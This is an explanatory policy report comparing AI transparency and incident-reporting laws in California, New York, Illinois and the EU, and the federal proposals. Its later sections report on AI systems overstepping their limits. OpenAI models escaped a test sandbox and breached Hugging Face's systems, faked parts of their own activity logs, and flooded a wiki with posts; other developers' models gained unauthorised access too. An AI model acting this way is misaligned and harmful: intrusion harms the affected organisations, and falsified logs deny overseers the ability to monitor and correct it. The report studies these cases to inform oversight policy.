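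The employees who speak publicly are not a representative sample. Employees who are satisfied with a company's safety work have little reason to write a resignation essay, which makes the public record more critical than the average employee's opinion. Others stay quiet because they fear a lawsuit or the loss of their equity, which biases the record in the opposite direction. Outsiders therefore learn little about how widespread a concern is by counting resignations, and would learn more from an anonymous survey of all staff.

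No document could refute Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives", but Robinson's claim that OpenAI's pace leaves too little room for care can be partly checked. For each of the 12 launches he worked on, an investigator could compare the time each safety team asked for with the time it was given. Magazine readers have no access to those records.

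## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

California's law requires the largest AI developers to make most of their disclosures public. The European Union requires developers to document most information for regulators and for businesses that build on their models, while the public gets little more than a summary of the training data. New York and Illinois have largely copied California, and Congress has not yet set a national rule.

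### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to regulate developers' conduct as well as their disclosures. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

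Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, found developers opaque about where they get training data, how they keep models safe and secure, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have in use. It recommended public disclosure, independent checks, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

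SB 53, also by Wiener, adopted much of this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

The biggest change from SB 1047 is that SB 53 drops the duty of care. In the law's opening findings, the legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but no later section requires it (full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A developer with weak precautions can comply by describing them accurately and sticking to them. SB 53 also does not cover two of the subjects on which the experts had found developers opaque: where training data comes from (California has a separate law on that)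 and how models affect people in ordinary use.

### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later work on the model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the law applies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never finishes.

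Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies with less advanced models. But a company's revenue doesn't always reflect how advanced its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and be required to tell the public only basic facts about it.

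Outsiders will also struggle to tell which models meet the law's definitions, because developers disclose little about training compute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets them.

New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

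The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Its rules for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold, and its definition of these models has no compute threshold, although non-binding guidelines from the European Commission use 10^23 operations as an indicative figure. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a study of how developers responded to the Act, describes how its duties increase with risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, automatically counts as posing "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The EU can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk.

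### What the public can read

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used in-house will evade oversight.

The company must also follow its framework. If it promises not to release any model that scores above a certain limit on a test of ability to help make biological weapons, and then releases one anyway, the Attorney General can now sue. Before 2026, the company would have broken only a voluntary promise.

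However, the company writes the promise, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for it. The company can also change its framework at any time, including by weakening its commitments, and has up to 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The duty to comply gives companies some reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already found numerical thresholds rare, and SB 53 does not require them.

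The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may make companies disclose more than California's law does. It covers the same ten topics, but a company must describe "in detail" how it handles them, whereas California asks only how it "approaches" them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the stricter wording will produce numerical thresholds. Much will depend on how officials interpret the law.

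The other main public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. What it must include depends on the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer gives its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
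- A large frontier developer adds summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework.

Customers could find almost everything on the shorter list on an ordinary product page. The longer list is more useful, but the leading companies already published most of it voluntarily, and SB 53 lets them put it in a system card. For those companies, this requirement mainly prevents them from publishing less, or later. Google published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model. A large developer that did that today with a model above the compute threshold would break the law.

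Developers still have some control over when a report is due because they decide when a model has changed enough to count as substantially modified. They must explain in the framework how they decide. This discretion matters more as companies release frequent updates between major models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so that researchers can use software to compare claims across models and companies.

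SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban covers statements outside the required documents, so it could apply to an interview or a social media post. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework either. A good-faith statement that was reasonable at the time is not a violation, which protects a company whose honest risk estimate turns out to be wrong. Like the duty to follow a framework, the ban is most effective when the developer's claims are precise.

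None of this gives the public a right to know about training data, energy use or how many people use a model, which are among the subjects that companies were most secretive about, according to Stanford's index. All three state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk.

In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main public datasets and whether the developer licensed data from rights holders, used customers' data, or used text generated by other AI models. For data collected from the web, the developer must list the top 10% of sites by the amount of material taken, with a shorter list for small companies.

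The summary might show a novelist that a company took a lot of material from a site that hosts pirated novels, but it doesn't list individual works, so she couldn't confirm that the company trained a model on her books. She might learn enough to start asking questions, but probably couldn't prove a copyright claim.

Article 53 also requires developers to have a copyright policy. In particular, they must identify and respect opt-outs, by which rights holders exclude their work from automated text and data mining. This is barely a disclosure duty, because the article does not require developers to publish the policy.

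Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies to make it clear when people are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is one. Generated text, images, audio and video must also carry a machine-readable mark, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add it. These rules help people tell whether a video is real, but they don't require companies to disclose how they built the system that made it.

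### What regulators receive

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its own staff use. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra, this part of the law did not yet require it to publish anything about the model.

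Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office may show them only to staff who need to see them. MATS researchers writing about internal deployment in 2026 wanted reports about as often, but with a redacted version for the public.

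The office may learn little from these summaries, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the full assessments. The developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the office in writing. The duty also applies to "any" assessment, so a company that made none would have nothing to send. That company might, however, be violating its own framework, which has to explain how it assesses risks from internal use.

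New York and Illinois tighten this slightly by requiring officials to agree to any different schedule. New York's law also differs in having a dedicated regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's. The amendment kept the new office, which the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists first among the protections that go beyond California's law.

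Large frontier developers will have to register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must:

- give their names, addresses and contact people;
- if privately held, identify everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, or did in the past five years;
- renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes;
- pay a share of the office's costs.

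The office will publish a list of registered developers, so the public will at least know which companies accept that the law covers them. A company that does not register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a firm of this size.

The New York office's power to write rules could matter much more than registration. It can consider requiring further reports or publications if it decides they would help safety and transparency. If companies respond to the law with vague frameworks, officials could ask for more without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable power.

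Illinois has adopted a similar registration system, which starts on 1 January 2027, but developers must renew their registration every year and the state's emergency management agency runs the system. Large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework, and from then on must also hire an independent auditor every year. The Act sets no later date for transparency reports or for the ban on misleading statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

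Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models). An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, the amount of computing used, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

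The AI Act requires companies to document information that many of them refuse to tell the public. They do not have to publish this documentation, but officials can obtain it. The weakness is that it stays in the company's files until someone requests it. If the AI Office lacks the staff to request and read it, the duty will achieve little beyond better record-keeping.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. Because these duties cover conduct as well as disclosure, the Act is more like SB 1047 than SB 53.

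The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The form lists the required information and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses that build on the model. Energy consumption, for example, is only for the AI Office and national authorities. A developer can fill in one form and give each recipient the relevant parts.

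Under the chapter on safety and security, companies send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a report on why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California, by contrast, requires companies to make the framework public from the start, and the state cannot ask for a fuller version.

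Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 53 still applies to both.

### What businesses that build on a model receive

Suppose a European bank wants to use a foundation model in a program that assesses loan applications. The bank did not train the model, but it will be responsible for the finished program, and from December 2027 the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to such programs. The bank cannot document the program properly unless it knows what the model was designed for and where the model tends to fail.

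Article 53 therefore requires the model's developer to give such businesses enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, and its acceptable use policy;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- what a business needs in order to build the model into a product;
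- its licence;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer prepared it.

Under the Code of Practice, a developer that has signed normally answers a business's request for further information within 14 days. The minimum list of information that developers must provide does not include test results, though a bank using the model would probably want to know how often it makes mistakes with financial documents. The general duty to explain the model's limits may cover this. But Article 53 also lets developers protect trade secrets, so a bank and a developer could disagree about how much information the bank should get.

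Developers of free and open-source models have fewer duties if the model poses no systemic risk. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other businesses, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify, a developer has to let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and publish its weights along with information about its architecture and how to use it. This published information covers some of what a business would need but includes little about the data.

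The laws in California, New York and Illinois give businesses that use a model no right to more information than the public gets. An American bank can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, and can ask for more in its contract. A large bank might get it, but a small company that pays for the model by credit card has little bargaining power.

### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. New York and Illinois also cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million but allow up to $3 million for later ones. All three states apply these penalties only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report would break the law, but none of the three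 Acts sets a fine for that violation.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion, which could exceed the cost of honest documentation. A large company could treat a $1 million penalty as a minor expense, but it would still have to worry about publicity from a lawsuit, and penalties for several violations could add up.

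The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers can be fined solely for supplying false or incomplete information. They have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so the public may have to wait for training summaries for some older models.

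| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration 2027, framework and audits 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Any general-purpose model, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| For the public | Safety framework and transparency report | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
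| For regulators | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration | Technical documentation on request, and risk reports on the most capable models |
| For businesses using the model | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Capabilities, limits and how to integrate the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

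### How developers on Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, along with datasets and small applications, so a change in how developers document their work might show up there. Mojica-Hanke and her co-authors, who work at the University of Passau, collected the site's public material up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine took effect. They searched more than four million repository cards (the pages on which owners describe a model, dataset or application), a million discussions and the notes attached to more than 70 million edits.

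They found 1,394 cards that referred to the AI Act, or about one in 3,000. Two people read and classified every match and agreed 96% of the time. They discarded about 1,400 false matches for the abbreviation "AIA", many from projects on Arosi, a Solomon Islands language whose international code is "aia".

Of the 1,394 cards, 1,129 made a claim about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners claimed that their model complied, while others said that whoever used it was responsible. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues observe that these statements focus on who is responsible and rarely explain how anyone complied, so readers cannot check them. Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner argued that the model had used too little compute, and wrongly attributed the 10^23 figure to the Act.

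Outsiders did little to police the rules. Fifteen discussions alleged a violation, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases. In the most concrete response, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, retired both, partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. If other developers do the same, disclosure rules could reduce the number of old models available as well as improve the documentation of new ones.

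The low count is weak evidence that developers are ignoring the law, as the study acknowledges. Many models on Hugging Face are small or specialised, and Article 53 may not apply to them. A company can also publish its training summary on its own website, or on Hugging Face without naming the Act. A better test would be to take the general-purpose models that clearly need a training summary and count how many have one.

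The study suggests that some developers misunderstand their legal position. Many may be relying on the open-source exemption, which doesn't apply to a model just because anyone can download it. A model also needs a suitable licence to qualify, and earlier research the study cites found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable one. The study recommends that Hugging Face provide templates and automatically check whether a model's documentation is missing anything the law requires. That would probably help hobbyists and small companies more than the largest developers, which have their own lawyers.

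### The contest over a federal rule

The United States has no national law of this kind, but members of Congress proposed several in 2026. The proposals differ on whether developers must only disclose risks or also reduce them, and on what should happen to the state laws.

The House proposal came first, on 4 June, when Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group responded that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

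By September, Senate negotiators were considering stronger powers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. The duty of care would revive nationally the kind of obligation that California dropped after Newsom's veto.

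Ten days later, four other senators, Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford, introduced a narrower bill, on transparency. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that it would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The agency has long experience of pursuing companies that deceive consumers, but not of assessing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

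The case for overriding state law is that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. So far the differences are modest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as an emerging common model with a shared core template, while Levi and colleagues at Skadden, another law firm, see an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right. A developer could probably write one safety framework that satisfies all three states, but it will soon have to register in two of them, report to three agencies, and hire an auditor, which only Illinois requires. This looks manageable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the state-by-state approach would be harder to defend if 20 more states each added a requirement.

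A three-year bar would have a larger effect than the current differences suggest, because much of the state law has not yet taken effect. If Congress passed one in early 2027, it would last until early 2030. Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, could start two years late, or never if Congress extended the bar. New York's office might have no chance to use its power to ask for more. The bar's wording is also ambiguous. A rule on how a company assesses models while building them seems to target development, but a rule on what it publishes at release might not.

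State laws already include ways to avoid duplicate requirements without an outright federal bar on those laws. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois would accept an equally strict federal standard in place of its entire Act if the standard also required equivalent independent audits. Under these provisions, Congress could spare companies repeated paperwork by setting a strong national rule, but a weak one would leave the state laws in place. Companies that want a single, lighter rule therefore have good reason to prefer the outright bar.

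None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could still override California's disclosure rules.

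## Must a developer report dangerous behaviour by its models?

American law rarely requires an AI developer to report dangerous behaviour by a model unless the behaviour has already caused serious harm. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a state official testified that the breach of Hugging Face in summer 2026 did not qualify. The European Union's reporting duty is vaguer but covers more kinds of harm, and OpenAI reported the breach there.

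### What incident reports add

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do, and a system card describes the tests it chose to run. Neither can include a failure that happens after it is published. For example, a company might write in its framework that it tests dangerous models in an isolated environment. Readers can't judge from this how well the isolation works, but a report that a model had escaped from the environment would give them some evidence.

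Reports from several companies can also reveal a pattern. If three developers each have one escape in a year, each might dismiss its own as bad luck, but a regulator who heard about all three probably would not. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that real incidents can help settle disagreements about how dangerous AI is. The main argument for requiring companies to disclose such incidents is that they may be reluctant to do so voluntarily.

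### Which incidents developers must report, and how soon

Under SB 53, a frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text in AGORA, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The duty therefore extends to models the company has not released.

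If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and losing control of a model meets it only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and began to interfere with a hospital's computers, the 24-hour duty might not begin until a patient had been hurt, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

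New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena report that New York and Illinois define such an incident exactly as California does. New York will therefore require faster reports than California, but for the same kinds of incident.

No US federal law specifically requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Some general laws could apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. These laws protect investors and people whose data has leaked, so a company that sees alarming behaviour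 in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, along with what they have done about them. The AI Act defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

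- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm.

The second item is the biggest difference from California. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter has to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt.

### Who can read the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so members of the public cannot demand to see them. The exemption also covers whistleblower reports and the summaries companies submit about risks from internal use of their models.

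From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office may have to keep its descriptions vague, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had an unusual incident.

Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the office, including a company whose systems a model has broken into. The office has to review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

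American officials might also learn from European authorities about incidents at American companies. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries that agree to protect it.

### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify in California?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left their test environment during an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach clearly falls outside three of them:

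| Kind of incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. There were no reported injuries, and the models' behaviour was the problem, not theft of their weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No. The damage was far smaller |
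| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but without any reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The breach had to meet every condition in the last row to qualify, and the first is deception. In their July analysis, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but might also have simply used every available means to complete the task. It was not yet public whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR investigators reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which makes it much easier to argue that the models were deceptive.

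The second condition concerns the type of test. SB 53 excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion by reporting that it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

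They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make a catastrophe slightly more likely, and the law presumably isn't meant to cover them all. But the law requires only that the incident demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, both of which the breach resembled. A successful attack on a real company also seems better evidence of this risk than a high score on a hacking test.

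On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but Snow testified before the investigators published what they found in the logs. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the breach.

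Even if Snow was right, the definition has a practical problem. A developer can't tell whether it has to report an incident until it knows whether its model was deceptive and how much the incident increases the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting system is supposed to produce this information. In this case, the best public evidence of deception came from an investigation that OpenAI allowed after it had disclosed the breach. If OpenAI had not disclosed it, nobody outside the company could have checked whether the law applied.

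### How the facts became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent was using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

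Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's cases involved three companies. Only days earlier, KQED had listed Meta among the developers that had not disclosed any similar events, and had warned that such events might still have occurred.

In late August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit AI research group, published the results of their investigation. OpenAI had given them access that no law required, and their report contained much more information about how the models had behaved than OpenAI's first announcement.

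Voluntary disclosure was quick and useful in this case. OpenAI published its statement well within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed, counting from Hugging Face's announcement. Independent experts, and even employees of OpenAI and its competitors, could then publicly discuss what had gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena think the investigation benefited from these discussions, which a confidential report to a state agency would not have started.

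But OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of what a company will do when nobody else has noticed a problem. Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced the attack and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. A day before the disclosure, OpenAI had also announced that it had paused another unreleased model after it escaped from its test environment. That is some evidence of greater openness, but it too came after Hugging Face's announcement.

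### What OpenAI could still keep to itself

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe what the models did but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said it contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

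Other incidents became public only because outsiders found them. On 4 September, researchers published a report on OpenAI agents that had been writing to DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, but the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

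A week later, other researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

European law did not bring these incidents to light either. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but did not report RubyGems or the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' posts does not neatly fit the Code of Practice's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

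In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes formal incident response plans, including some specifically for AI safety incidents. Such plans tell staff what to do but don't necessarily require the company to inform anyone outside it. The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework meant to speed up its reporting of misaligned behaviour, and disclosed further cases. The framework is better than no published standard, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events, and that expanding those laws would be a more durable solution than voluntary disclosure.

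A voluntary system also discourages disclosure because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. After July, OpenAI faced a legislative hearing, an investigation and demands from members of Congress for its records. A competitor with an equally serious but undiscovered incident would have faced none of these.

### Europe's first test of its rules

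The AI Office could seek more information than companies volunteered. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. SB 53, by contrast, gives California's Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand more than the short report.

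Europe's powers may not cover every incident of this kind. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers could dispute how this exclusion applies to the Hugging Face breach, which involved both a released and an unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It would be harder to apply the Act to an escape involving only unreleased models, even though these are often the most capable.

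### Proposals to widen reporting

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it supported only after Governor Newsom had signed it. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

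This would cover what happened at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the wiki, where the agents wrote posts but are not known to have taken anything confidential. It also would not cover a model that deceived OpenAI's staff or sabotaged its safety research without affecting another company. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, but he also joked about the company's claim to have supported SB 53.

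In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that the proposed requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepts that the protections may also be necessary. His objection applies mainly to monitoring and security, which OpenAI says have been expensive and have delayed its research. Writing a short report after an incident costs much less, and SB 53's compute threshold would exempt most small companies from both.

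However, a wider duty to report could give companies a reason to monitor less if it started when a company discovers an incident, as SB 53's 15-day deadline does. To prevent the same problem with risk assessments, Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for them. A minimum standard for monitoring would serve the same purpose.

Arnold and Llerena's own proposal goes further than OpenAI's. They would require companies to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if it does no harm. They would also include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Regulators would be able to adjust the list as they learned more, and to investigate serious incidents. They would then be able to ask questions that SB 53's short report leaves out, such as:

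- how secure the test environment was;
- whether the instructions or incentives in the test encouraged the behaviour;
- how long the company took to detect the incident and alert the people it affected;
- whether there had been similar incidents before.

In early September, state legislators Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the New York and Illinois laws, urged the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development. Independent organisations would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators said the agreement should not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Verification could reveal some incidents, but only if companies agreed to it. Wiener also believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered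 the breach.

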